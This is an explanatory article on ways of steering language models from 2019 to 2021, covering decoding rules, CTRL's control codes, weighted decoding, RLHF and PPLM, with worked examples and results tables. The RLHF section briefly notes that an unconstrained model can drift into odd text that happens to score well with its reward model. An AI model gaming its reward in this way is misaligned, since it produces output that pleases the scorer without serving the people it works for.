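# Steering language models without reward training, 2019 to 2021: prompts, control codes and guided decoding

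## How a language model generates text and where it can be steered

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can therefore also produce it, one small piece at a time. Steering a model means getting it to produce a particular kind of text, such as text on a chosen topic, in a cheerful tone, without insults, or in answer to a question. Between 2019 and 2021, most developers did this by wording the model's input carefully, putting labels into its training text, or using a second program to alter its choice of each next word. Developers later did much of this by training the model on human judgements, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

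The earlier methods may have been too weak or too brittle, which is a common explanation for the switch to RLHF. But this explanation mixes what developers wrote about the methods while using them with what people concluded after RLHF had replaced them.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

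p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x is the text, x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is everything before that position. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in a large body of text. A base model has had only this training.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. Suppose the prompt is "The soup was" and only three next tokens are possible, with these invented probabilities: "cold" (0.5), "good" (0.3) and "delicious" (0.2). Suppose also that a full stop is the most likely token after both "cold" (0.2) and "good" (0.4). Then "cold." has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and "good." has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

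The model supplies only the probabilities, and a separate decoding rule picks the tokens. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest next token, so here it produces "cold." and misses "good.", which is more probable as a whole. Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by keeping several partial texts and comparing their running scores. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which gives "cold" half the time. Developers usually limit the randomness of the draw. A temperature T below 1 favours likelier tokens by raising each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling; at T = 0.5, the probability of "cold" rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. Top-k sampling allows only the k likeliest tokens, and nucleus sampling adds tokens, likeliest first, until their total probability passes a threshold.

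The choice of decoding rule can by itself change the quality of an answer. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling will sometimes produce a wrong answer even when the model's probabilities are sound. Greedy decoding would fix that case, but it tends to repeat phrases. Any comparison of steering methods therefore depends partly on the decoding settings.

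### Why a base model does not obey a request

Next-token training includes no goal of giving users what they want, so the model continues a request as it would any other text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" because its output takes on the style and content of the text before it. This is useful for extending a passage but unhelpful when the user wants a reply.

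The best-known example comes from GPT-3, GPT-2's larger successor, in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the published continuation was a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike of OpenAI explained why in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A writing exercise on a web page may well be followed by other exercises like it.

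One selected completion is not enough to establish how often this happened, and Leike was speaking on the day OpenAI announced a replacement as its default. But his explanation follows from how developers train a base model. The InstructGPT paper of March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, makes the same contrast between predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

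### Prompts, labels and changes during generation

The easiest way to steer a model is through its prompt. A user can write the beginning of a document in which the wanted text would naturally come next. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got summaries out of GPT-2 by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, since people online write that before a summary. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each of two datasets and found only 6 accurate in each. A few-shot prompt also includes several worked examples of the wanted behaviour.

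Prompting requires no training and no access to the model's internals, but its effect is indirect. Keskar and colleagues gave this as a reason to look beyond prompts in 2019, writing that prompts give only "a rough guide or starting point". They wrote this before GPT-3 existed, so it doesn't establish how well prompts worked on later models.

Developers can also put labels into the training text. If every hotel review in the training data begins with a label for reviews, the model learns the probabilities of tokens given that label, and a user can later supply the same label to ask for a review. Such a label is a control code. The chain rule still applies, with the code c as a further condition at every step:

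p(x | c) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t, c)

CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, was trained with control codes from the start. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, needed less training because they started with an existing chatbot. They labelled each reply in a set of conversations by a property, such as how rare its words were, and trained the chatbot further with the labels as an extra input. Both approaches require training before a code has any effect. Writers sometimes call control codes an "inference-time" method. Users do steer at inference, when the finished model is run, but the term is misleading about how the model was made.

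The remaining option, called guided decoding, is to intervene while the model is generating text. The base model's weights stay fixed, and an outside signal changes the next-token probabilities, either directly or by changing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers used to compute those probabilities. PPLM (December 2019) uses a small classifier to adjust the activations, and GeDi (September 2020) uses a second language model to reweight the probabilities at each step.

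### The shared goal in Bayes form

Call the wanted property the attribute, a. It might be a positive tone or the topic of politics. A base model gives p(x), the probability of a text in general. A user who wants positive text needs p(x | a), the probability of a text given that it is positive. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

The factor p(x) is the base model's probability for the text, and it keeps the output fluent and plausible. The factor p(a | x) is the probability that a given text has the attribute. A classifier used to estimate it is called an attribute model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and appears because the full rule also divides by p(a), which is the same for every text and so does not affect how texts rank.

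Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used this form to explain the appeal of PPLM. The expensive part, p(x), already exists, and p(a | x) can be tiny. Continuing the soup example, suppose a classifier gives each candidate text the chance of being positive that stands in the third column. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Next token | Base model | Classifier | Product | Steered probability |
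|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| good | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| delicious | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.40 |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 0.48. "Cold" has dropped from first place to last. "Delicious" is the most positive word but ranks below "good" because the base model gives it a lower probability. Developers often add a strength setting, which raises the classifier's factor to a power. Cubing the factor puts "delicious" first, at 0.53. As the strength increases, the base model has less influence on the choice of word, so the text may read less naturally. Dathathri and colleagues warned that text which follows only the attribute model soon becomes unrealistic.

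The exact calculation is harder in practice than the small table suggests. The classifier must score every possible next token at every step, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, and it must do so while the text is still unfinished. The guided methods differ largely in how they deal with these two problems.

### Weighted decoding, the forerunner

The idea of altering the scores during generation is older than GPT-2. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built a poetry generator in which users could move sliders for sentiment, alliteration, repetition, cursing and other features of style. At each step the program scored every candidate word w as

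score(w) = log p(w | x_<t) + Σ λ_i f_i(w)

and added the score of the words already chosen. Each f_i measures a feature of the word, such as whether it appears on a list of curse words, and λ_i is the weight on that feature. A word that the user had asked for got +5 and a banned word −5. Because the scores are logarithms, adding 5 multiplies a word's chances relative to the others by about 148.

In 62 completed tasks, online workers rated a default poem and then at least five versions they had adjusted with sliders. In 71% of the tasks they gave some adjusted poem more stars than the default, and the default was the best in only 10%. This is weaker support for the sliders than it looks, because with six or more poems to choose from, the default would be the best in only about 17% of tasks even if the sliders did nothing.

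In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (2018), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues replaced most of the hand-made word features with trained models that scored repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice. They added the weighted scores to the base model's log-probability during beam search. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the combined score has the same form as Bayes' rule with several attributes. Crowdworkers preferred the guided text for 47% of the book passages and the base model's text for 32%. For hotel reviews, the figures were 47% and 34%. The scorers targeted general writing quality, so these results don't show how well the technique would control tone or topic.

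By February 2019 See and colleagues had compared weighted decoding with labels in a chatbot, and they gave an early report that weighted decoding was brittle. Their version of it could act only on properties of single words. To discourage questions, they lowered the scores of words such as "how" and "what", which also discouraged harmless sentences like "I'm learning how to knit". Raising those scores could produce "What???????". When they asked for rarer words, a moderate weight gave a sensible follow-up question about the user's law studies, but a high weight gave a string of fragments from several languages. The weight at which the output became nonsense varied from one example to the next.

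Labels gave a narrower range of control than weighted decoding but produced less nonsense. A label could not reduce repetition, because the training data held too few repetitive examples, and a label for staying on the partner's subject had very little effect. Weighted decoding worked for both. See and colleagues did not recommend giving up either method, and people rated their chatbot higher with a combination of controls than with none.

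### Fine-tuning and RLHF

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to predict examples of the wanted output, using the same next-token objective as in its original training. In its post announcing GPT-2, OpenAI suggested fine-tuning on Amazon reviews to get "even more detailed control" over star rating and category.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between outputs. The model produces several continuations of the same prompt, and a person picks the best. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the continuations that people pick. They then fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates text, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's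 weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Without a constraint, the language model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model.

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on human preferences in September 2019. With 5,000 four-way comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the base model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Copying made 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, but OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says the labelers had probably rewarded it because it was quick to check, and calls the results "mixed".

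The mathematics of this training is surprisingly close to guided decoding. If r is the reward for a continuation y of a prompt x, ρ is the original model and β sets the size of the penalty, the best possible fine-tuned model π is

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) e^(r/β)

The base model's probability is again multiplied by a factor for how good the text is. If the reward is the logarithm of an attribute model's probability and β is 1, this is exactly the Bayes form, and a smaller β has the same effect as a higher strength setting. RLHF does the extra computation for steering once, in training, while guided decoding does it for every token.

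RLHF and classifier-guided methods usually differ in their signal as well. For positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning on the score of a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases. Both models had changed weights, so the gap must come largely from the signal. The comparison covers only one task, and the judges came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the training choices. Still, it is a reason for caution about later comparisons in which RLHF beats a classifier-guided method, because some of the advantage may come from the human judgements, which guided decoding could also have used.

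### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| September 2019 | Salesforce releases CTRL; OpenAI publishes its RLHF experiments on GPT-2 |
| December 2019 | Researchers at Uber AI and elsewhere publish PPLM |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, with few-shot prompts as its main method |
| September 2020 | Salesforce researchers publish GeDi |
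| January 2021 | OpenAI puts an early version of InstructGPT on its API, the service through which customers use its models |
| December 2021 | Anthropic and DeepMind describe assistants made with long prompts |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT, trained with human feedback, the default on its API |

RLHF for language models is thus older than most of the methods that people now describe as coming before it, so "before RLHF" can only mean before it became standard in products. The developers of the other methods also knew about RLHF. Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with the GPT-2 that OpenAI had tuned for positive sentiment, and objected that OpenAI's approach required fine-tuning the entire model separately for each attribute.

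Practice looked quite different by 2023. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) sorted the popular techniques into four groups: editing the training data, supervised fine-tuning, RLHF together with a related method that uses written principles, and controls on prompts and finished outputs. It did not give guided decoding a separate group.

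## CTRL: control codes built in during training

Salesforce researchers released CTRL in September 2019 so that users could name the kind of text they wanted instead of hinting at it in a prompt. The model has 1.63 billion parameters, and Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* called it the largest publicly released language model to date.

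### How the codes got into the training text

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on 140 GB of text from sources that included Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books, news, product reviews and 45 forums on the website Reddit. They took the control codes from where each text came from, so nobody had to label anything by hand. There were more than 50 codes, including these:

| Code | Text that carried it in training | Codes that could follow |
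|---|---|---|
| Books | Project Gutenberg | none |
| Reviews | Amazon product reviews | "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Links | Web pages | a full or partial web address |
| Questions | Questions with short answers | "Q:" and "A:" |
| Horror | The Reddit forum r/nosleep | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Legal | The Reddit forum r/legaladvice | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Notion | The Reddit forum r/unpopularopinion | "Title:" or "Text:" |

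The researchers cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code for the source at the front of every sequence, so even a passage from the middle of a novel began with "Books". More specific codes, such as star ratings, appeared only where they belonged in the text, often at the start of a document.

Training then minimised the usual next-token loss with the code added as a condition:

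L(D) = −Σ_k Σ_i log p_θ(x_i^k | x_<i^k, c^k)

Here θ is the model's weights, x^k is the k-th sequence in the dataset D, and c^k is its code. The loss contains no separate reward for following the code, so the model learns to use the code Reviews only as far as knowing that a text is a review helps it predict the next token. The code should help most at the start of a sequence, because after a few sentences the text itself shows that it is a review.

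Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips.

### What a user could do

Users had to type a control code first and could follow it with a prompt. In the instructions published with the software, Keskar and colleagues told users who were getting nonsense to check that their first token was a valid code, and suggested the Links code to anyone with no preference.

CTRL could continue the same prompt very differently depending on the control code. It continued "A knife" with a satisfied customer's account of a kitchen knife under the code Reviews, and with a scream and a weeping spider under Horror. It continued "My neighbor is" with a complaint about rude neighbours under Relationships, and with a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal. With no prompt, CTRL wrote praise for a hair product when given Reviews and "Rating: 5.0", and a complaint about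 a flimsy case when given Reviews and "Rating: 1.0".

Web addresses allowed finer control. Each web page in the training data began with its address, so a user could invent an address and get a matching page. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The story was about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. An address containing "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story when the site was CNN and a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder when it was an entertainment site.

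The facts in these stories were less reliable than their style. The web address for the 2007 story contained a September date, but the story described Bush meeting Tony Blair, whom Gordon Brown had replaced as prime minister that June. It also included an invented quotation from Blair.

Users could also mix codes. The translation data consisted of sentence pairs in shuffled order, so text generated under the Translation code changed subject abruptly from one pair to the next. When the researchers put an English–German pair about losing weight after the code Diet, CTRL kept alternating between the two languages and stayed on the subject. When they put a French headline after Politics, it generated a French post about American immigration policy, although they had found no such examples in the training data.

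### Penalized sampling

To avoid both the wrong answers that sampling can produce and the repetition of greedy decoding, Keskar and colleagues decoded almost greedily but added a penalty for tokens that had already appeared. If s_i is the model's raw score for token i, T is the temperature and g is the set of tokens generated so far, then

p_i ∝ exp(s_i / (T · I_i)), where I_i = θ if token i is in g, and 1 otherwise

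Here θ is the size of the penalty, not the model's weights. The researchers found that greedy decoding with θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthfulness and variety. Suppose a word already in the text scores 6.0 and a new word scores 5.5. Dividing by 1.2 lowers the first score to 5.0, so the new word wins. A used word with a score of 8.0 drops only to about 6.7 and still wins, so the model can repeat words that are clearly needed. The formula assumes positive scores, because dividing a negative score by 1.2 brings it closer to zero and makes the repeated word more likely.

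Penalized sampling works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough, as Keskar and colleagues acknowledged. In one of their published examples of this problem, CTRL correctly gave Canberra as the capital of Australia under the Questions code. It then added a question about Canberra's population and answered 650,000, when the city had fewer than 500,000 people. The code had produced an answer in the right form, but the model was still continuing a list of questions, much as GPT-3 later did with the moon landing.

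### Working back from a text to its source

Since CTRL gives a probability for any text under any code, it can also be run in reverse, to estimate which source a text most resembles. Keskar and colleagues called this source attribution and used Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

The factor p(c) is the probability of each source before the text is considered. Using each source's share of the training data favoured the largest sources too heavily, so CTRL gave every source the same value. The ranking then depends only on how well each code predicts the text. GeDi later used the same reversal to steer a different model.

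The released software reports the result as perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts the text better. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", Keskar and colleagues reported a perplexity of 21.2 under Legal, 24.6 under Finance and 27.9 under Saving. If each of the eight words is one token, the sentence is about 3.3 times as probable under Legal as under Finance. Other cases were much closer, such as a dictionary-style definition of anarchism that scored 34.4 under Wikipedia and 34.5 under News.

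Small changes to the text could alter the ranking. With a full stop, "Global warming is a lie." ranked closest to r/unpopularopinion, followed by r/conspiracy. Without the full stop, the closest match was r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, and r/conspiracy dropped out of the top three. Salesforce explained that the first version is a complete statement, while the second may be the start of a longer sentence. That explanation is sensible, but it means the attribution can depend on a punctuation mark that a user might easily leave out.

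Keskar and colleagues warned against using the rankings to judge whether a claim is true. Contradictory claims often appear in the same sources. For example, r/science was among the top three sources for both the claim that global warming is a lie and the claim that it is real.

### How well did the codes work?

The CTRL paper supports its claims about control with samples. It does not report control success, the share of outputs that people or a classifier judged to have the wanted attribute. *Putting Text Generators on a Leash*, a short article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out the lack of quantitative evaluation. The samples show that a code can change the output, but not how often it does so or how often the text goes wrong. The PPLM and GeDi teams later scored CTRL against their own methods, and the GeDi team reported that CTRL drifted into product reviews when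 given openings from books.

Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, fine-tuned CTRL to write one-sentence arguments. Each code named a topic, a side and an aspect, as in "nuclear energy CON cancer". They used automatic classifiers to sort about 1.6 million sentences on eight topics by these labels, and trained for around five days on a single graphics processor. They generated 7,991 arguments from each of two models, one fine-tuned on Reddit comments and the other on general web text.

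A program found the requested aspect, or a synonym, in 79% of the Reddit model's outputs and 74% of the web model's. Schiller and colleagues also trained a version without sorting the arguments by aspect, then gave it codes that included aspects. Only 8% of its outputs contained the requested aspect, even though every aspect had occurred somewhere in its training text.

The figures for taking the right side are harder to interpret because the classification service that judged the outputs had also labelled the training data. Any systematic mistakes it made could have passed into the model and then counted as successes, and no people checked whether the outputs followed their codes. The service compared each output with the side named in its code, and the F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. It judged another 14% to 16% of the outputs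 not to be arguments.

Without punctuation after the control code, the first argument generated was usually a very short phrase, because the model treated the code as part of the start of a sentence. Adding a full stop or a colon prevented this.

### What a source label can express

An assistant has to answer whatever the user asks, and it should be honest, polite and willing to admit that it does not know. Control codes do not fit this job well because of their design. Keskar and colleagues did not make this argument, and they were not trying to build a general assistant, although Salesforce mentioned question answering and "generic dialogue" as possible uses.

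Developers have to choose the codes before training, so a user who wants something that no code covers can only use the prompt. Schiller and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can add new codes with a modest amount of training, but they still needed a large set of labelled examples for each topic, which makes this a poor way to handle requests that nobody has anticipated.

A more serious problem is that most of CTRL's codes name a source, which combines subject, format, tone and habits. The samples published with the software show unwanted habits appearing along with the wanted subject. Under Running, CTRL wrote a post about a first five-kilometre run and then added "Edit 2: Wow, thanks guys!", because Reddit users often update their posts this way. Under Saving, it produced the title "How to get a free credit report", which sounds like advice, but the text below was a request for help from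 someone who had been trying for months to get one. People post on such forums mostly to ask questions, so a code for their posts also steers the model towards asking questions. A source label could not stand for honest answers that admit uncertainty, because no large website consists of them.

Labels can describe more than a text's source. Star ratings express a judgement, and the labels that See and colleagues gave their chatbot described properties of a reply. If people had rated a large number of answers for honesty and usefulness, developers could have trained a model with those ratings as codes and asked for the highest one. The mathematics of CTRL would allow this, but raw text from the internet rarely comes with such ratings, and Keskar and colleagues had designed their codes to use only what the text already contained.

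Codes are also better at selecting text to imitate than text to avoid. CTRL learns p(x | c), which has no term for excluding a kind of text. A user can request horror with the Horror code, but avoiding insults requires a code for text without insults, and someone must first have sorted the training text that way. *Putting Text Generators on a Leash* discussed whether a method like CTRL could reduce abuse by suppressing certain genres, such as political disinformation. Developers could remove a source or decline to give it a code. But much of CTRL's training text came from general web pages, which span many genres and share the single code Links, so leaving out one code would not remove the genre.

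Keskar and colleagues made a reasonable case for control codes. A code lets people get text in the style of a particular community "without having to understand how to prompt with particular linguistic patterns". In their view, a code's effect is also more predictable, and it can still steer the text when the prompt stays the same. Because the codes come from structure already in the data, the model can train on a large, varied collection of text, including questions and translations, without specializing in one task.

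The first part of this case is convincing for broad choices such as a review or a news story, but users had to learn the list of codes, and some names are misleading. The code Alone stands for a forum for people who do not want children, and *Putting Text Generators on a Leash* wrongly assumed that the code Legal would cover contracts. The claim that codes do not harm a model's general abilities has less support, because Keskar and colleagues did not compare CTRL with the same model trained without codes. They left open whether such a model could match the best translation systems while keeping its general abilities.

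In 2019, CTRL's developers planned to add more control codes and finer ones, such as codes for the author, title and chapter of a book. They gave no sign of thinking that control codes had failed.

### The release

Salesforce published the full-sized model. Keskar and colleagues argued that openness is central to science and that voluntary bans on research had proved inadequate for technologies with many uses. Salesforce added that researchers needed access to such models to detect machine-written text and guard against misuse. It acknowledged that generated text could influence political and economic decisions, and that falsely attributing text to people or organisations could harm them. The CNN story generated by CTRL, with its invented quotation from Blair, shows how the codes could make false attribution easier.

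Before the release, the team considered how people might misuse the model and consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops guidance on responsible AI. External members of Salesforce's ethics council also gave advice. Keskar and colleagues published some of the questions the review raised, including how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. In a code of conduct, they asked users not to promote or profit from violence, hate, environmental destruction, human rights abuses or damage to people's health. They also gave an email address where users could report what they were doing with CTRL. The code had no legal force, as they acknowledged, and was meant to encourage users to think about the consequences.

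These precautions relied on people outside the model. The developers presented control codes as a way to give users more control over the text, and did not claim the codes would prevent harmful output or stop a user from asking for it.

The choice of codes may have helped slightly to limit misuse. In April 2020, the developers added a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits. According to a summary of the card by the software agency DEV.co, they deliberately left out codes for Twitter and Instagram to reduce misuse, and advised against generating text without human oversight. Harmful stereotypes could also appear in text that looked harmless, according to the same summary, such as an apology containing a slur. A later notice, which the account xurantju added to CTRL's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the release as "for research purposes only" and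 recommends that users check accuracy, safety and fairness before deploying the model.

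## PPLM: a small classifier pushes the model's activations

In December 2019, Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber AI, introduced the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which avoids CTRL's fixed list of codes. PPLM leaves GPT-2 unchanged, and the user chooses the attribute only when generating text. The attribute model that guides the text can be as simple as a list of words.

Low cost was a large part of PPLM's appeal. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) cited a cost of $61,000 for training one large model. Without PPLM, researchers who couldn't afford that had to use a public model that might not suit their task, fine-tune one and risk damaging its abilities, or train a much smaller model.

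PPLM makes the wanted kind of text more likely to be generated. A developer could instead generate texts at random until one meets the attribute model's criterion, but Uber dismissed this approach because so few texts are about any given topic that it could take an extremely long time.

### One step of generation

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network in which each layer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token processed so far. The key helps determine how much that token counts when the model computes the next one, and the value is the information it contributes. Programs cache these numbers to avoid processing the whole text again for every new token. Earlier text affects later predictions only through this cache, so PPLM changes nothing else.

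To choose one token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. GPT-2 runs on the text so far (a forward pass), which gives the next-token probabilities p. The cache at this point is H.
2. The attribute model estimates log p(a | x), the log-probability that the text has the attribute.
3. A backward pass computes the gradient of this score, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each cached number. PPLM takes a small step in the direction that raises the score and adds it to ΔH, the total change to the cache, which starts at zero.
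4. PPLM repeats the first three steps with the altered cache. Dathathri and colleagues used 3 updates for topics and 10 for sentiment.
5. GPT-2 runs again with the cache H + ΔH, which gives altered probabilities p̃.
6. PPLM combines p̃ with the original p and samples a token from the ten likeliest.

The rule for each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH) with respect to ΔH

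The step size α controls how strongly PPLM steers the output, and at α = 0 the output is ordinary GPT-2 text. ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The researchers used γ = 1 for sentiment, which makes every update have length α, however steep the gradient is.

PPLM uses a single gradient to shift the probabilities of all of the roughly 50,000 possible next tokens together, which avoids having to score each one, one of the two difficulties of guided decoding. The altered cache also carries over to later tokens, so the text moves gradually towards the attribute. However, PPLM only approximates the Bayes form, and α has no fixed relation to the probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

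### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

For topics, the attribute model was a bag of words, meaning a list of words whose order doesn't matter. Its score is the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a | x) = log Σ_i p(w_i)

The researchers took word lists for seven topics from an educational website. The science list includes "atom", "laws", "research" and "telescope". A word list needs no training, and it can raise the probability of related words that are not on it. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws", so the changes to the cache had shifted the subject of the text as well as the probabilities of particular words.

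The formula favours words that were already fairly likely. If "laws" has a probability of 0.004 and "telescope" has 0.0001, a given increase in the model's raw score for "laws" raises the total 40 times as much as the same increase for "telescope". *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), an independent examination, identified PPLM's focus on common English words in the lists as a problem and tried giving the words different weights.

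The word-list measure also counts a listed word as a success when it appears in the wrong sense. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prompt "The pizza" towards outer space, GPT-2 wrote about a restaurant with "a wide variety of seating space" and then repeated "space" until the sentence became incoherent.

Sentiment is harder to capture in a list of words, so the researchers trained a single-layer classifier on film reviews labelled by sentiment. Its input is the average of GPT-2's internal representations of the tokens, and it has 1,025 adjustable numbers for each class, against 345 million in GPT-2. To show where the text is going, the score should take the next token into account, but PPLM has not chosen it yet. PPLM instead feeds GPT-2 a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and the classifier scores the result. This extends the text by only one token,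 so the classifier still has to score unfinished text, which is the other difficulty of guided decoding.

The classifier worked on openings unrelated to films. With positive steering, "The chicken" led to praise for a moist and perfectly cooked meal. With negative steering, it became "The chickenpox epidemic" and led to a warning about flu. The second text is negative, but it expresses no opinion of chicken. The classifier cannot ensure that the sentiment is about the subject the user named.

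### Keeping the text readable

If PPLM only raised the attribute score, the text would soon turn into nonsense. The sentiment classifier was trained to separate positive sentences from negative ones, not sentences from gibberish, so its gradient can lead to strings that score highly but that no person would write. Uber's example is "great great great great great". To prevent this, PPLM uses GPT-2's original probabilities in two ways.

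The first is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the altered probabilities have moved from the original ones. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty in training. PPLM subtracts it from the attribute score during each update, and the researchers usually multiplied it by 0.01.

The second comes after the updates, when PPLM takes a weighted geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities:

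final probability ∝ p̃^γ_gm · p^(1 − γ_gm)

Dathathri and colleagues found that values of γ_gm between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Suppose the updates have raised one word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5, while another's has stayed at 0.3. With γ_gm = 0.9, the first word scores about 0.21 and the second 0.30, so the first now ranks lower because of the very low probability GPT-2 originally gave it. A word with an original probability of zero could never appear.

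These guards reduce the damage, but the step size α still has to be chosen carefully. The researchers generated a series of science texts that all began with "The potato", changing only α. Up to 0.005, GPT-2 wrote ordinary descriptions of the plant. At 0.01, their usual setting for topics, it wrote about a health study, and the text stayed readable and scientific in style up to 0.04. At 0.05 it wrote one sentence and then repeated the word "experiment" over and over. At 0.1 the repetition started within the first sentence.

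The limit varied between texts. Two other potato texts collapsed into "experiment" and "science" at 0.03, which had caused no trouble in the series. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented the collapse. For topics, the researchers also changed only the cache entries for the last five tokens and made smaller updates when the listed words were unlikely to fit, since a topic word needs to appear somewhere in the text but not everywhere.

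The text at 0.01 was readable and scientific in style, but its content was false. It said Johns Hopkins researchers had found that potatoes are more toxic when grown on genetically engineered wheat and corn.

### What steering and reranking each contributed

Dathathri and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2: unsteered, with reranking, with steering, and with both. For reranking, they generated ten texts, threw out repetitive ones, and kept those the attribute model scored highest (three for topics, one for sentiment). The topic test used 20 openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and produced 420 texts per version. The sentiment test used 15 openings, such as "The potato" and "The president of the country", and produced 90 per version.

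Nine hired annotators compared the texts in pairs, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. They chose the text that better matched the attribute, or answered "both" or "neither". Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Annotators also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
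|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from steering, which reduced fluency only slightly. Reranking had fewer on-topic texts to choose from, because GPT-2 seldom wrote about the chosen topic without steering. Even so, keeping three texts out of ten could have raised success from 11% to about a third if the word lists had reliably picked the right ones. The small gain from reranking suggests that the lists were a poor way to judge finished text, even though they were useful for steering.

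The results for sentiment were quite different. Steering alone did no better than reranking alone and produced much worse text. Combining the two worked far better than either, since steering made the wanted sentiment more common and reranking then picked a good example. The researchers described the combined version's fluency as similar to that of unsteered GPT-2, which somewhat overstates the similarity, since the score fell from 3.54 to 3.29. Still, the combined version avoided most of the fluency loss caused by steering alone.

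The automatic measure of fluency, perplexity, did not show this loss. The researchers computed it with an older language model, and it averaged 42.1 for unsteered GPT-2 and 41.8 with steering alone, although people rated the steered text three quarters of a point lower. A developer who used perplexity to set the steering strength would not have noticed the loss.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise clickbait. Steering alone lowered the share of texts that people judged to be clickbait from 36.3% to 33.3%, and reduced fluency from 3.46 to 2.85. Steering with reranking raised the share to 60.7%, with a fluency of 2.97. Together with the sentiment results, this suggests that PPLM with a trained classifier depended heavily on choosing among several generated texts.

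Success also varied widely by topic. With steering and reranking, it was 69.4% for politics, 64.4% for computers and 61.7% for science, but 40.6% for law and only 27.2% for the military. (The published figures for steering alone on space and computers, 4.7% and 5.8%, are probably misprints, because the average over the seven topics would then be about 34% and not 46.9%.)

### Comparisons with CTRL and weighted decoding

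Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM, with both steering and reranking, to three other methods. Annotators again judged the texts in pairs.

| Other method | Attribute | Texts per method | Other method's success | PPLM's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Five topics | 100 | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| CTRL | Sentiment | 30 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Weighted decoding | Seven topics | 420 | 35.7% | 47.8% |
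| Weighted decoding | Sentiment | 90 | 18.9% | 61.1% |
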